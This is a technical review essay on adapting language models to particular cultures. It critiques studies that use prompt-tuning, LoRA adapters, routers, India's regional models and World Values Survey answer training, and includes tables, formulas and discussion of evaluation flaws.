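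| South Korea | 66.2 | 76.0 | 66.5 | 76.2 | 70.6 |
| Iran | 62.0 | 74.8 | 60.7 | 78.6 | 67.3 |
| Algeria | 55.1 | 72.6 | 58.0 | 74.1 | 63.5 |
| Average | 66.3 | 77.6 | 67.1 | 78.7 | 71.3 |

(For Iran after prefix-tuning on Spain, the paper's appendix prints 71.2%, the same figure as for South Korea. The average here uses the 67% from the paper's heat map, which fits the text.)

Under both methods, scores for every country were highest with that country's own training data. The own-country advantage was 10.6 points for prompt-tuning and 7.4 for prefix-tuning, compared with 0.1 for Qwen in the Arab experiment, so the effect of training can be strongly country-specific.

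The effect on other countries depended on the method. With prefix-tuning, all thirty pairings of a training country with a different test country beat the untrained model, by about five points on average. With prompt-tuning, the average gain was 0.7 points, with 18 pairings improving and 12 getting worse. Training on Spain, Mexico or South Korea lowered the score for Iran by two to four points. Le Bellier notes that Mexico and Spain were each other's best foreign training country under prompt-tuning, and links this to their shared language and history. China and South Korea showed no such pattern. These differences are weak evidence that similar cultures help each other, because they are a few points at most, while scores for single pairings had standard deviations of 2 to 12 points across runs.

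Learning the answer format can't explain the own-country advantage, because all six countries' questions have the same format, but it could explain the spillover. As a control, Le Bellier used prompt-tuning to train a model on a mixture of all the countries' questions, with phrases like "in Spain" removed. This model averaged 46.8% on the six ordinary tests, almost 20 points below the untrained model. Le Bellier concludes that learning the format is not enough to improve scores.

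Training on questions that don't name a country is too weak a control to support the conclusion, because the wrong options in this dataset are right answers for other countries. Without a country, "What is a common snack for preschool kids?" has four defensible answers, and the training data marks one as correct more or less at random. After training, the model got only 28% of such questions right, when guessing would get 25%, so it had in effect been trained to guess. Arithmetic questions in the same format would again be a better control, especially for prefix-tuning, where nearly all the spillover occurred.

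The own-country gains could come partly from a shortcut. The model trained on Spain, for example, could pick any Spanish-looking option regardless of the country in the question. This would rarely lower its scores on other countries. *BLEnD* covers 16 countries and regions, and each question draws its three wrong options from the other 15, so a Spanish answer should appear in only about a fifth of the questions about Iran. Comparing the Spanish model's results on Iranian questions with and without a Spanish option would show whether it used the shortcut. Le Bellier did not report that comparison or any test of general reasoning.

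### Training on values, testing on insults

In *From Surveys to Narratives*, Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a harder test, checking whether adapters trained on a culture's values made models better at recognising what people in that culture find offensive. They covered ten cultures, each defined by a language and a place, such as Arabic in Iraq and Jordan or Portuguese in Brazil.

They drew on three kinds of training data:

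- Answers to the World Values Survey, with reworded copies of the questions.
- Wikipedia's article on each culture, between about 3,700 and 15,600 tokens long.
- NormAd, the collection of etiquette stories that includes Sarah eating with her left hand. It supplied 239 samples for Arabic but only 27 for Korean.

They trained a separate rank-64 LoRA adapter for each culture on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and on the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The test used about 68,600 texts from 59 datasets, mostly of hate speech, insults and threats.

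The next table gives F1 scores for the base version of Llama after training on survey data. The third and fourth columns are calculated from the paper's results for every adapter on every test. The last column gives the scores for a single adapter trained on all ten cultures.

| Test culture | Untrained | Own adapter | Other nine adapters | Combined adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 12.0 | 11.0 | 17.9 | 33.4 |
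| Bengali | 17.1 | 18.6 | 22.4 | 23.2 |
| Chinese | 32.8 | 39.4 | 38.2 | 28.4 |
| English | 14.9 | 20.9 | 19.8 | 17.1 |
| German | 23.8 | 34.4 | 28.7 | 36.8 |
| Greek | 38.2 | 34.6 | 36.2 | 15.1 |
| Korean | 26.1 | 40.1 | 31.8 | 37.1 |
| Portuguese | 19.9 | 19.4 | 20.2 | 17.9 |
| Spanish | 31.0 | 23.7 | 28.4 | 25.6 |
| Turkish | 22.0 | 27.6 | 28.7 | 39.3 |
| Average | 23.8 | 27.0 | 27.2 | 27.4 |

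Training raised scores by a little over three points on average, and which culture's values the adapter had learned made no difference. The Arabic adapter scored lower on Arabic than all nine others. (For this model, the per-culture scores listed under "single-culture adaptation" in the paper's main results are averages over all ten adapters, so they don't show how a culture's own adapter did.) Adilazuarda and colleagues attribute the gain to better instruction following, since the share of unusable answers fell from 20% to 15%.

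Some adapters were better than others overall. On the base model, the Korean adapter beat the other nine on seven of the ten tests. On the instruction-tuned version, the Spanish adapter was best on eight. It is hard to see how Korean or Spanish values would explain both results.

### When adapters stay distinct

Adilazuarda and colleagues measured how distinct the adapters were with a score they call C-DIST. If $M_{ij}$ is the F1 score of culture $i$'s adapter on culture $j$'s test, then

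$$D=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\frac{M_{ii}}{\max_j M_{ji}}.$$

$D$ is the average of how well each culture's own adapter scores relative to the best adapter on that culture's test. It is 1 if every adapter is the best one for its own culture, but also if all ten adapters behave identically, because they then tie for best on every test. A high $D$ can therefore mean either that the adapters specialised or that training hardly changed the model. The second seems likely for Qwen, which had the highest $D$ after survey training, 0.92, because its average F1 differed from the untrained model's by only about a point.

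Adding NormAd to the survey data raised $D$ from 0.76 to 0.89 on the instruction-tuned Llama, from 0.81 to 0.83 on Gemma and from 0.92 to 0.94 on Qwen. For Llama, the detailed results also allow a comparison without the flaw. With survey data alone, a culture's own adapter reached 76% of the best score on its test and the other adapters reached 72%. The figures were 78% and 79% with Wikipedia added, and 88% and 80% with NormAd added. NormAd's etiquette stories seem to have made the adapters more specific, but even then the matching adapter scored highest on only one of the ten tests.

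Adilazuarda and colleagues think stories work better than survey answers because a NormAd story shows a rule being applied in a situation, which gives the model something to act on, whereas a survey answer states an attitude and an encyclopaedia article gives background. This is plausible, but they did not test it, for example by rewriting the same norms as plain statements. They did check whether the texts themselves differed more between cultures. They turned the data into vectors with a multilingual sentence model and found no clean separation by culture in any of the three sources. The amount of data doesn't seem to be the deciding factor either. With NormAd added, the Turkish adapter had only 35 stories and reached 98% of the best score on its own test, while the Arabic one had 239 and reached 80%.

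A more basic problem with the Wikipedia data was that the adapters trained on articles about the culture of Portugal for Brazil, of Spain for Argentina and Mexico, and of England for the United States.

Parts of the test also measure culture poorly. Three of the six datasets in the Korean test contain English posts from Twitter and Reddit, and several other cultures' tests include spam detection. Even an adapter that captured Korean values perfectly would gain little advantage on such tasks. The absence of an own-culture advantage therefore reflects both the limits of survey data and the weaknesses of this test.

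### What happened to MMLU

Adilazuarda and colleagues used MMLU to check whether cultural training interfered with factual knowledge. The table shows F1 scores on the cultural test, then on MMLU. Scores for the trained models are averages over three runs.

| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 / 45.4 | 40.4 / not given | 49.1 / not given |
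| Survey | 29.6 / 42.8 | 39.2 / 45.3 | 48.1 / 68.3 |
| Wikipedia | 35.4 / 26.3 | 36.7 / 8.2 | 44.2 / 58.3 |
| NormAd | 38.4 / 19.6 | 37.1 / 8.1 | 48.3 / 65.6 |
| Survey + Wikipedia | 31.2 / 49.0 | 37.3 / 47.1 | 46.0 / 68.2 |
| Survey + NormAd | 40.9 / 50.4 | 40.0 / 55.2 | 47.7 / 67.5 |
| All three | 38.2 / 52.6 | 37.9 / 64.9 | 44.1 / 67.3 |

Only Llama clearly improved on the cultural test. Gemma and Qwen ended up below their untrained scores with every mix of data.

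The MMLU scores look alarming for the models trained on NormAd alone, but those models had not necessarily forgotten any biology. After that training, 72% of Llama's MMLU answers and 83% of Gemma's were invalid, and the evaluation code counts an invalid answer as "A". The code looks for a letter after the marker "### Answer:". The survey data uses that marker in every example and the NormAd data never does. This probably explains why adding survey data brought the invalid answers down to zero and the scores back up. (The caption to the invalid-answer figures calls the NormAd-only rows "purposely inflated" without explaining the phrase, so the exact percentages may not be reliable.)

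The MMLU gains are also hard to interpret as gains in knowledge. Llama's score rose from 45.4 to 52.6 after training on all three sources, but a few thousand words about Greek culture and some etiquette stories would not teach a model chemistry. Llama probably got better at giving its answers in the expected form. The paper gives no untrained scores for Gemma and Qwen, so it doesn't show whether they gained or lost.

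Adilazuarda and colleagues trained each adapter once on survey questions in English and once on questions in the culture's own language. For the English adapter, the two datasets should be identical, yet the two MMLU scores on the instruction-tuned Llama were 42.8 and 49.2. This 6.4-point difference gives an idea of the noise, and it is larger than the average effect of survey training on this model, a loss of 2.6 points.

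### Interference and the router

A separate adapter for each culture makes sense if training shared weights on one culture interferes with what the model learns about another. A model trained on both Turkish and American data receives conflicting answers to the same question. For example, the "OK" hand sign is offensive in Turkey but fine in the United States. *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a system called CultureManager to avoid this conflict.

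CultureManager generates its own training data. GPT-4o writes search queries about a culture and a task, a search agent collects web pages, and GPT-4o turns them into about 1,000 training examples per culture in the task's format. Each culture then gets its own LoRA adapter. A router selects the adapter for each input text. The router is the original model, prompted to choose the most relevant culture from a list or to answer "Others", in which case no adapter is active.

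A router can also blend adapters. In *CuMA* (2026), the output of a layer is

$$h'=W_0h+\sum_i g_i\,B_iA_ih,$$

where the weights $g_i$ depend on the user's demographic profile. Zhang and colleagues' router amounts to setting one $g_i$ to 1 and the rest to 0, or all of them to 0 for "Others".

Zhang and colleagues tested CultureManager on two sets of tasks. In the first, Llama-3.1-8B had to detect content such as hate speech and spam, with two tasks for each of five cultures. In the second, Qwen-2.5-7B had to judge answers to CulturalBench's human-written questions about customs in five countries. Three cultures appear in both sets, so the tests covered seven in all, although the abstract mentions ten.

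Their evidence that cultures interfere is thin. They trained models on survey answers, either from one culture at a time or from all five together. On the detection tasks, F1 averaged 43.5 with separate models and 39.9 with a shared one. With a larger, reworded version of the same survey data, separate models averaged 47.9 and the shared one 50.2. The shared models also did better on CulturalBench, by 2.6 points with the plain survey data and 0.9 with the reworded data. The shared model scored higher in nine of the twenty single-culture comparisons. Adilazuarda and colleagues had a similar result on the instruction-tuned Llama, where their combined adapter averaged 34.6 and the separate ones 28.0.

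CultureManager averaged 54.9 on the detection tasks and 60.0 on CulturalBench, 4.8 and 6.0 points above the best shared survey model. But it differed from that model in both its training data and its separate adapters. To isolate the effect of the adapters, Zhang and colleagues trained one shared model on all of CultureManager's data. They report that it did worse than the separate adapters, and that the gap was larger than with survey data. They attribute this to the mix of task templates, which they say increased the interference. Each culture in this benchmark has its own tasks, so the adapters may have helped by separating tasks as much as by separating cultures.

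CultureManager's 4.8-point lead is also less impressive than it looks, because more than half of it comes from Chinese spam detection, where CultureManager scored 63.5. A filter that labeled every message as spam would score about 65 on that test, if the reported F1 is for the spam class. On a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, CultureManager raised the Arabic average from 65.1 to 67.6 and the Bengali average from 33.0 to 50.7. The survey-trained models scored slightly below the untrained model on Arabic.

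The router chose the right culture more than 95% of the time on most tasks. Routing is easy when the text is in Bengali or the question names Germany. It would be harder for a person in Dhaka writing in English, or for translation between two cultures, which Zhang and colleagues left for future work. The router also does not address spillover within an adapter. Zhang and colleagues tested each adapter only on its own culture, so the Turkish adapter's effect on answers about Spain is unknown.

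Another option is to make one adapter sensitive to context. In *CoCoA*, Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models on pairs of items such as sikhye, a Korean drink, and espresso, with each pair shown in two contexts. The model learns to prefer the Korean drink after a sentence that mentions Korea, and to stay balanced after a neutral one like "Alone at home, drinking". Across four models and ten language settings, the share of comparisons in which the foreign item outranked the local one fell from 43% to 24% when the sentence named the culture and stayed at 50% when it was neutral. Lee and colleagues had expected the two goals to conflict and added a step to reconcile their gradients, but leaving it out made essentially no difference. In this case, at least, one adapter could learn both behaviours without a router.

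### India's regional models

The three studies discussed so far trained models on material about a culture, but many developers of national models have trained on a language instead. Agarwal and colleagues compared six global models with six models made for Indian users, which have 7 to 24 billion weights. Most of the Indian models were trained from a known global model, which makes it possible to see what the regional training changed.

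Agarwal and colleagues placed each model on the two-axis map of the World Values Survey and found that the Indian models did not match India's values. With ordinary prompts, the United States was closer to India on the map than any of the six Indian models was. Telling the models that they were an average person from India barely changed their positions. Sarvam-M, made by the Indian company Sarvam, was the closest of the six, but Mistral-3.1-24B, the model it was built on, was closer to India than Sarvam-M was.

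They also used 94 opinion questions on which Indians and Americans differ. For each question they took the similarity between the model's answers and India's, subtracted the similarity to America's, and divided by the largest difference the question allowed:

$$\text{nCAD}=\frac{\text{Sim}(m,\text{India})-\text{Sim}(m,\text{US})}{1-\text{Sim}(\text{India},\text{US})}.$$

A score of +1 means a model's answers are fully Indian, and −1 means they are fully American. Agarwal and colleagues could not run this test on GPT-4o, and none of the other eleven models leaned significantly towards India. Sarvam-M scored about −0.22, further towards America than Mistral. Training a model on one country's survey answers can change how it answers questions like these, and sometimes changes its answers for other countries too, but these models had no such training.

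To test cultural knowledge, Agarwal and colleagues used 46 questions about India and 20 about the United States from CulturalBench. The table shows the accuracy of each global model and of the Indian model built on it.

| Global model → Indian model | India | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B → Gajendra-7B | 57% → 45% | 69% → 59% |
| Llama-2-7B → Airavata-7B | 57% → 52% | 69% → 70% |
| Gemma-7B → Aryabhatta-8B | 50% → 53% | 82% → 74% |
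| Mistral-3.1-24B → Sarvam-M-24B | 81% → 79% | 92% → 87% |

Gajendra and Sarvam-M got worse on both countries. Only Aryabhatta improved on India, gaining less than three points, but it lost more than eight points on the United States. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that regional training displaces general knowledge without reliably adding local knowledge.

Only the larger drops are convincing. Agarwal and colleagues asked every question 120 times with the options in different orders, which makes a two-point difference statistically significant, but that is still only about one question in 46. The comparison may also be flawed, because developers often start from a raw base model, while Agarwal and colleagues compared the resulting models with the instruction-tuned version of that base. They argue that instruction tuning adds no facts. But it does make a model better at answering multiple-choice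 questions, so part of Gajendra's loss may only mean that Meta's instruction tuning was better.

A general problem with following instructions does not easily explain Sarvam-M's results on the etiquette stories from NormAd, because it should have lowered the model's scores on both Indian and American scenes. Given only the name of the country, Mistral judged 61% of the Indian scenes correctly and Sarvam-M 35%, close to the 33% expected from guessing. On American scenes, Sarvam-M scored four points higher than Mistral. In one scene, Emily passes the salt at a friend's house in India using only her left hand. Mistral answered that this was not acceptable, and Sarvam-M answered that it was.

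Agarwal and colleagues also had 115 Indian participants write short essays, some of them with suggestions from Sarvam-M or GPT-4o. When the essay was about food or a public figure, 92% of Sarvam-M's first suggestions were not Indian. When one participant chose Independence Day as a favourite festival, Sarvam-M suggested a barbecue. Essays written with Sarvam-M's help were only slightly more like unaided Indian essays than those written with GPT-4o (average similarity 0.575 against 0.559).

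### Language without cultural content

Agarwal and colleagues mainly blame the data rather than the method. They read the technical reports and found that Nanda, Airavata and Gajendra relied on English instruction datasets machine-translated into Hindi or other Indian languages, with little original Hindi text. Translation keeps the cultural content of the English source, so a question about Thanksgiving, for example, is still about Thanksgiving in Hindi.

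*INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) distinguishes regional knowledge that is easy to find in English reference works from knowledge recorded mostly within one linguistic community, such as folk practices or the names of local dishes and instruments. A model can usually learn the second kind only from native-language or specialised regional sources, so even a large set of translated instructions will contain very little of it.

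Direct tests also suggest that a model's language ability and its cultural knowledge are separate. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, Uzor, Lemofouet and Anyanwu (2026) asked models in English and in Igbo about the culture of the Igbo, a people of Nigeria. Most models already had gaps in their cultural knowledge in English, and switching to Igbo mainly lowered the quality of their language without significantly widening those gaps. If fluency and knowledge are separate problems, training aimed at fluency probably won't close the knowledge gaps.

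The *BLEnD* experiment also suggests that the training data matters. Le Bellier used prompt-tuning, which trained only a tiny fraction of the model's weights, and every country still gained more from its own data than from any other country's. Prompt-tuning can therefore produce country-specific improvements when the examples are about the country and resemble the test. *MSQA* (2026) offers some further evidence. On French questions, the French-oriented CroissantLLM scored 13.1%, while Qwen3, a general multilingual model of the same size, scored 3.6%. But the two models differ in more than their French data, and 13% is still a low score.

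Poor data can explain why the Indian models learned so little about India, but not why Gajendra lost twelve points on Indian questions that its starting model could answer. That loss looks more like forgetting, which depends on how long the training runs, how many weights it changes and whether it mixes in older material. An adapter that the user can switch off would at least preserve the original answers. Krutrim-2 also fits the data explanation awkwardly. An Indian company seems to have trained it from scratch, yet it still leans strongly towards American opinion. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that the web text used for such training is itself too Western.

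Researchers could separate the two causes by training copies of the same model on equal amounts of translated Hindi, original Hindi and English text about India, with the same settings each time. The content would be the cause if only the copy trained on translated Hindi failed to improve its answers about India, and the training procedure would be the cause if all three copies lost what they had known before. None of the four studies made this comparison.

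Even good Indian data would not settle which regions' customs a single "Indian" adapter should learn. *Common to Whom?* (2026) asked people in five regions of India about everyday customs, and all five regions agreed on only 39.4% of the questions. On the rest, the adapter would have to favour some regions over others. The eight models in that study already favoured Central and North India, choosing answers from those regions 30–40% more often than expected.

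## Training on one country's survey answers

India's regional models learned Indian languages but still expressed American opinions. A more direct way to change those opinions is to train a model on the target country's typical answers to the World Values Survey. If the developer keeps some questions out of the training data, comparing the model's answers to those questions with people's real answers can show whether the model has moved closer to the country's views or has only memorised the answers it was trained on.

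### The CultureLLM recipe

Li, Sitaram and colleagues (2024) set the pattern for this kind of training in *CultureLLM*. They picked 50 survey questions and had GPT-4 reword each one several times, keeping the answer the same. They then trained a separate copy of GPT-3.5 for each of nine cultures, at a cost of about six dollars per copy. For the statement that men make better political leaders than women, for example, the United States model learned to answer "disagree" and the Arabic model "strongly agree". The rewording could change a question's meaning. In one of the paper's examples, a question about making one's parents proud becomes a question about bringing them "vanity".

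The nine models beat the original GPT-3.5 by 8.1% on average, on tests that had little to do with surveys. The tests were nearly the same hate-speech and insult datasets that Adilazuarda and colleagues later used. A single model trained on all nine cultures gained a little over 4%. On two general reasoning benchmarks, most of the trained models scored at least as well as GPT-3.5.

The main comparison scored each model only on its own culture's tests, so it cannot show whether models have an advantage on their own country's tests. Adilazuarda and colleagues checked for this advantage with an open model and found none on average.

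### Sixty-three personas and one question

Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, tested training on survey answers with a question left out of the training data, "How important is God in your life?" People answer it on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 10 (very). They chose this question because countries differ so much on it. The average answer is 2.8 in China, where 52% of people answer 1, compared with 6.4 in Slovakia and 6.7 in the United States, where 39% answer 10.

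Czolgowski and Iyasele described a persona to the models, such as an American man aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education, and asked for that person's answer rather than a whole country's opinion. Combining three countries, two sexes, four age groups and three levels of education gives 72 personas. They kept the 63 that matched at least ten real respondents: 23 Chinese, 23 Slovak and 17 American. Each model answered 100 times per persona, which gave a spread of answers to compare with the real respondents' answers.

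The models were Gemma3-12B from Google, Qwen3-4B from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Bielik-11B-v3 from the Polish group SpeakLeash. Slovakia stood in for Poland, which is missing from this wave of the survey. Gemma was tested only before training, because the software that ran it did not give access to its weights.

### How far apart two sets of answers are

To compare the model's answers with people's, Czolgowski and Iyasele used the normalized Wasserstein distance. It measures how far one would have to move the model's answers along the scale, on average, to turn them into the human answers. For a scale from 1 to 10 it is

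$$\hat W_1=\frac{1}{9}\sum_{k=1}^{9}\left|F_H(k)-F_M(k)\right|,$$

where $F_H(k)$ is the share of people who answer $k$ or lower and $F_M(k)$ is the same share for the model. Dividing by 9, the largest possible move, puts the result between 0 (identical answers) and 1 (everyone at one end and the model at the other).

Suppose 60% of a group answer 10, 40% answer 5, and the model always answers 5. To match the group, 60% of the model's answers must move up five steps. That is an average of three steps across all answers, so the distance is 3/9, or 0.33. The formula gives the same result because the two cumulative shares differ by 0.6 at each of the five values from 5 to 9 and are equal at every other value.

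If the model always answered 7, the distance would fall to 0.29, although nobody in the group answers 7. A model can therefore improve its score by shifting its single answer along the scale, without learning how opinion in the group divides.

Bielik started out much like the model in the example. For American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium education, it answered 5 about 90% of the time, while 37% of the real respondents answered 10. The distance was 0.365.

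None of the models was closest to its home country before training. Bielik's average distance was 0.173 for Chinese personas, 0.249 for Slovak ones and 0.288 for American ones. Qwen, the Chinese model, averaged 0.436 for Chinese personas, the largest distance of any model for any country. It kept answering 7 or 8 where Chinese people mostly answer 1. Czolgowski and Iyasele suspect that the human raters whose judgments shaped Qwen preferred polite, moderately religious answers, but they did not test a version of Qwen from before it was trained on those judgments.

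### What the training did

Czolgowski and Iyasele could train two models, Bielik and Qwen, and for each they picked the five personas it served worst. All five were American for Bielik and Chinese for Qwen. They ranked personas by the lower end of the distance's confidence interval, because distances are noisy for small groups of respondents.

The training data were those personas' answers to other survey questions, on subjects such as politics, the economy and family life. Removing every question about religion left 1,180 examples for Bielik and 1,003 for Qwen. Each example used the most common answer among the respondents who matched the persona. A rank-16 LoRA adapter took under 15 minutes to train. The table shows the average change in distance on the question about God, with negative numbers indicating improvement.

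| Personas | Bielik, trained on Americans | Got worse | Qwen, trained on Chinese | Got worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The five targets | −0.058 (−16.8%) | 0 of 5 | +0.082 (+13.9%) | 4 of 5 |
| Other American | +0.008 (+6.3%) | 6 of 12 | −0.047 (−13.5%) | 1 of 17 |
| Slovak | −0.032 (−10.4%) | 3 of 23 | −0.001 (+1.6%) | 10 of 23 |
| Other Chinese | +0.077 (+50.2%) | 20 of 23 | +0.085 (+27.6%) | 16 of 18 |

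Bielik's targets all improved, by between 14% and 21%, but other American personas hardly benefited. Averaged over all 17 American personas, the distance fell only from 0.288 to about 0.277. The targets may have gained more because the researchers chose the personas for which Bielik's answers were furthest off. A general rise in its answers would help those personas most, even if Bielik had been trained on five other Americans.

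The training made Bielik less accurate for Chinese personas. Its five worst personas were all American before training, and afterwards all five were Chinese and aged 50 or over. The distance for Chinese men over 65 with little education rose from about 0.125 to 0.439, which is larger than the distance for any American persona before training.

The figure of 50.2% makes the average damage sound larger than it was, because the Chinese personas started from small distances. After training, their average distance was about 0.250, still lower than the American average, and the country averages had moved closer together. Overall, though, the training added more error than it removed. With all 63 personas weighted equally, Bielik's average distance rose from about 0.232 to 0.245. Czolgowski and Iyasele are therefore slightly too generous when they say that training redistributes error rather than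 removing it.

After training, Qwen did worse on the personas the training was meant to improve and on most other Chinese personas. It did better on American personas, even though none appeared in the training data.

### Why the overall test found nothing

Czolgowski and Iyasele also ran a standard test for side effects, a paired t-test on the 58 personas outside the training data. It found no significant change in either model. The calculation for Bielik shows why:

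$$\frac{23(0.077)+23(-0.032)+12(0.008)}{58}\approx 0.02.$$

The Slovak gains cancelled much of the Chinese losses. Because the countries moved in opposite directions, the individual changes also varied widely, which further weakened the t-test, since it divides the average change by a measure of that variation. The p-value was about 0.08 before correction for running several tests and 0.325 after. For Qwen, the corrected p-value was 0.875, even though 16 of the 18 other Chinese personas had got worse.

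A developer who reported only the overall test would have called both adapters free of side effects.

### One shift for every persona

Czolgowski and Iyasele suggest that the adapter learned a direction, such as "answer higher", and applied it to every persona. In the earlier example, 60% of the religious group answer 10 and 40% answer 5, while the model answers 5. Suppose that in a secular group 80% answer 1 and 20% answer 5, while the model answers 1. Raising both of the model's answers by two points reduces the distance for the religious group from 0.33 to 0.29 but increases it for the secular group from 0.09 to 0.22. The model still tells the groups apart as well as before, because its answers for them remain four points apart.

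This broadly fits Bielik's results. Slovaks are about as religious as Americans, so higher answers matched them better too. But the shift probably varied in size between personas. The distance for elderly Chinese men with little education rose by 0.31, so their answers must have moved by at least 2.8 points on the scale. The average rise in distance for Chinese personas corresponds to only 0.7 points.

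As further evidence, the paper reports a correlation between the change in a persona's error and its cultural distance from the training country. For Bielik the correlation is 0.57, so personas from more distant countries tended to get worse. But cultural distance here is only the difference between two countries' average answers about God, so it takes just three values: 0 for Americans, 0.3 for Slovaks and 3.9 for Chinese. The correlation therefore mostly reflects the Chinese personas doing worse than the rest. Slovaks improved and the remaining Americans did not, which is the reverse of what distance would predict. For Qwen the correlation is −0.71, so the pattern is the opposite of Bielik's and the most distant personas improved most. A better predictor than distance is whether the model's answers for a group were too high or too low before training.

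What an adapter adds depends on its input, and the input here names the country, so an adapter could learn to treat countries differently. The paper therefore goes too far in saying that the adapter cannot distinguish "this persona needs higher answers" from "all personas need higher answers". The models that Lee and colleagues trained did learn to respond to such cues, but their training data included neutral sentences as a contrast. Bielik's training data contained only American personas, so it gave no examples of the difference. Czolgowski and Iyasele suggest adding a penalty for getting worse on other groups. Mixing in some Chinese and Slovak examples might work as well. Switching the adapter on only for American users would prevent the harm to the Chinese personas, but results would still get worse for half of the remaining Americans.

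### Culture or a habit with numbers

Czolgowski and Iyasele interpret Bielik's result as cultural transfer, because the adapter learned from questions about politics and family and improved on a question about God. But the adapter may have only learned to give higher numbers, since the training examples used the same template as the test, which asks for a single number. That would produce the same improvement for Americans and the same damage for Chinese personas. It could also explain why training Qwen on answers from secular Chinese people made its answers more religious. Reversing the scale, so that 10 means "not at all important", would distinguish the two explanations. If the adapter had learned something about American religion, its numbers should then go down.

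The paper's results section describes Qwen's answers as moving up, but its discussion describes an attempted move down. The numbers support the upward move, since lower answers would have brought Qwen closer to people who mostly answer 1. The paper also describes Gemma as answering 7 for nearly every persona, whatever the country, which conflicts with its average distance of 0.199 for Chinese personas. A constant answer of 7 would be more than four points from the Chinese average, a distance of at least 0.4.

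The design also lacks the comparison needed to test for an own-country advantage. Bielik was trained only on Americans' answers and Qwen only on Chinese people's answers, so nobody knows whether Slovak data would have helped Bielik's American personas just as much.

The two models differ in too many ways to tell why one improved on its targets and the other did not. Czolgowski and Iyasele tentatively attribute the difference to size, since Bielik has 11 billion weights and Qwen 4 billion. But Qwen also started with larger errors, was trained on fewer examples from a different country, and came from a company with its own training methods. The results rest on one question, three countries, one prompt wording and one training run per model.

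Another weakness is the use of modal answers. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) notes that a single target answer compresses the disagreement within a country. On the question about God, for example, a model that had learned the most common American answer perfectly would always say 10, but the American average is 6.7. Its distance from the American population would be (10 − 6.7) / 9, or about 0.37. Always answering 1 for China would give a distance of 0.20. Both distances are worse than Bielik's averages before any training.

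*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) found a similar problem in models trained on survey answers from twelve countries at once. The models matched more individual answers, but their answers varied less than people's do.

### German and Mexican versions of six models

da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026), in *Population Fidelity*, ran a broader test. They took six open models with roughly 2 to 31 billion weights and used the CultureLLM recipe to train a German and a Mexican version of each. The German versions learned from Li and colleagues' own German data. For the Mexican versions, the researchers rebuilt the data from Mexican respondents alone, because the original Spanish set mixed Mexico with Argentina. All the training text was in English.

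The test used four survey questions that were not in the training data, about happiness, political position, attendance at religious services, and whether most people can be trusted. The researchers divided respondents from Germany, Mexico, Australia, Russia and the United States into as many as 687 demographic groups and had each model answer as members of those groups. They measured both the probabilities the model gave each option and the answers it wrote out. With six models, four questions and two measures, there were 48 comparisons for each training country.

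They kept two results apart. Center alignment is 1 minus the normalized Wasserstein distance between the model's average answers and the population's. The Population Fidelity Score asks for more:

$$\text{PFS}=(S_{\text{acc}}\cdot S_{\text{adapt}}\cdot S_{\text{struct}})^{1/3}.$$

- Accuracy, $S_{\text{acc}}$, is 1 minus the average distance between the model's answers for a group and that group's real answers.
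- Adaptability, $S_{\text{adapt}}$, compares how far apart the groups are in the model and in the survey. It is 1 if the typical gap between two groups is the same size in both, and 0.5 if the model's gaps are half or double the real ones.
- Structure, $S_{\text{struct}}$, is the rank correlation between the model's gaps and the real ones, with negative values set to zero. It is high if the groups that differ most in the survey also differ most in the model.

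A model that gave every group of Germans the German average would have perfect center alignment and a score of zero. The table shows the average changes after training.

| | German training | Mexican training |
|---|---|---|
| Center alignment, target country | −0.084 | +0.038 |
| Population Fidelity Score, target country | −0.021 | −0.010 |
| Comparisons in which that score rose | 18 of 48 | 18 of 48 |
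| Population Fidelity Score, other four countries | −0.019 | −0.035 |
| Comparisons in which that score rose | 38.0% | 32.3% |

Training on Mexican survey answers moved the models' average answers closer to Mexico's, but training on German answers moved them away from Germany's, by about as much as Bielik had moved away from Chinese respondents. Both kinds of training made the models worse at reproducing the differences between groups within a country. With German training, the decline was about the same for Germany and the other countries. With Mexican training, it was somewhat larger for the other countries than for Mexico.

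The Mexican gain in center alignment seems partly specific to Mexico. In the smallest model, Qwen3-VL-2B, the gain was 0.103 for Mexico and only 0.023 for the five countries together. This is one of the few signs in these experiments that survey training can move a model towards a particular country.

The changes in the fidelity score are too small to show that training did harm. Repeating the written answers with new random seeds could shift a single comparison by about 0.07 in Germany and 0.11 in Mexico. Under one alternative definition of the score, the average change in Germany becomes a gain of 0.016. Structure had a median of only 0.06 across all the models and questions, so the score also has little room to show improvement or damage there. The safest conclusion is that the recipe did not reliably benefit the target population.

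A comparison with a simple baseline supports that reading. da Silva and colleagues calculated how accurate a model would be if it gave every demographic group the target country's average answers. The German versions never beat this baseline in 48 comparisons, and the Mexican versions beat it once.

Training appears to have shifted Qwen3-VL-2B's answers about trust in much the same way for everyone. When the model wrote out its answers, its center alignment across the five countries was 0.59 before training, 0.35 after German training and 0.75 after Mexican training. Because there were only two options, an alignment of 0.35 means that the model's average was off by 65 percentage points. After German training, the model gave exactly the same answers for a typical pair of groups, whatever their countries.

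These results are also evidence against model size as the explanation for Bielik and Qwen. Of the six models, only Muse-Glimmer-30B and the much smaller Gemma-4-E4B improved their average fidelity score across all the questions under both kinds of training. The largest model, with 31 billion weights, was not among them.

### Training on the whole spread of answers

The CultureLLM recipe teaches one answer per question, which may be why German training overshot. If 55% of a country chose one of two options, a model that learned always to choose it would overstate its share by 45 points. Da Silva and colleagues therefore tried two other kinds of training data on Qwen3-VL-2B, both teaching the full distribution of answers.

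Training on country-level distributions from 46 countries raised the model's median fidelity score from 0.26 to 0.33 and its median center alignment from 0.84 to 0.88. Part of the gain may come from memorization, because the training data included the questions about happiness and trust for four of the five test countries. In the German and Mexican versions, median fidelity fell to 0.16 and 0.09.

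The other dataset covered only the United States. It contained about 71,000 answer distributions from 22 subgroups of Americans, so the model learned how opinion divides within that country. When the model was tested on groups from all five countries, its fidelity score fell in six of eight comparisons. It rose in the other two, both on religious attendance, the test question that overlapped most with the training data.

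## Preference training with judgments from native speakers

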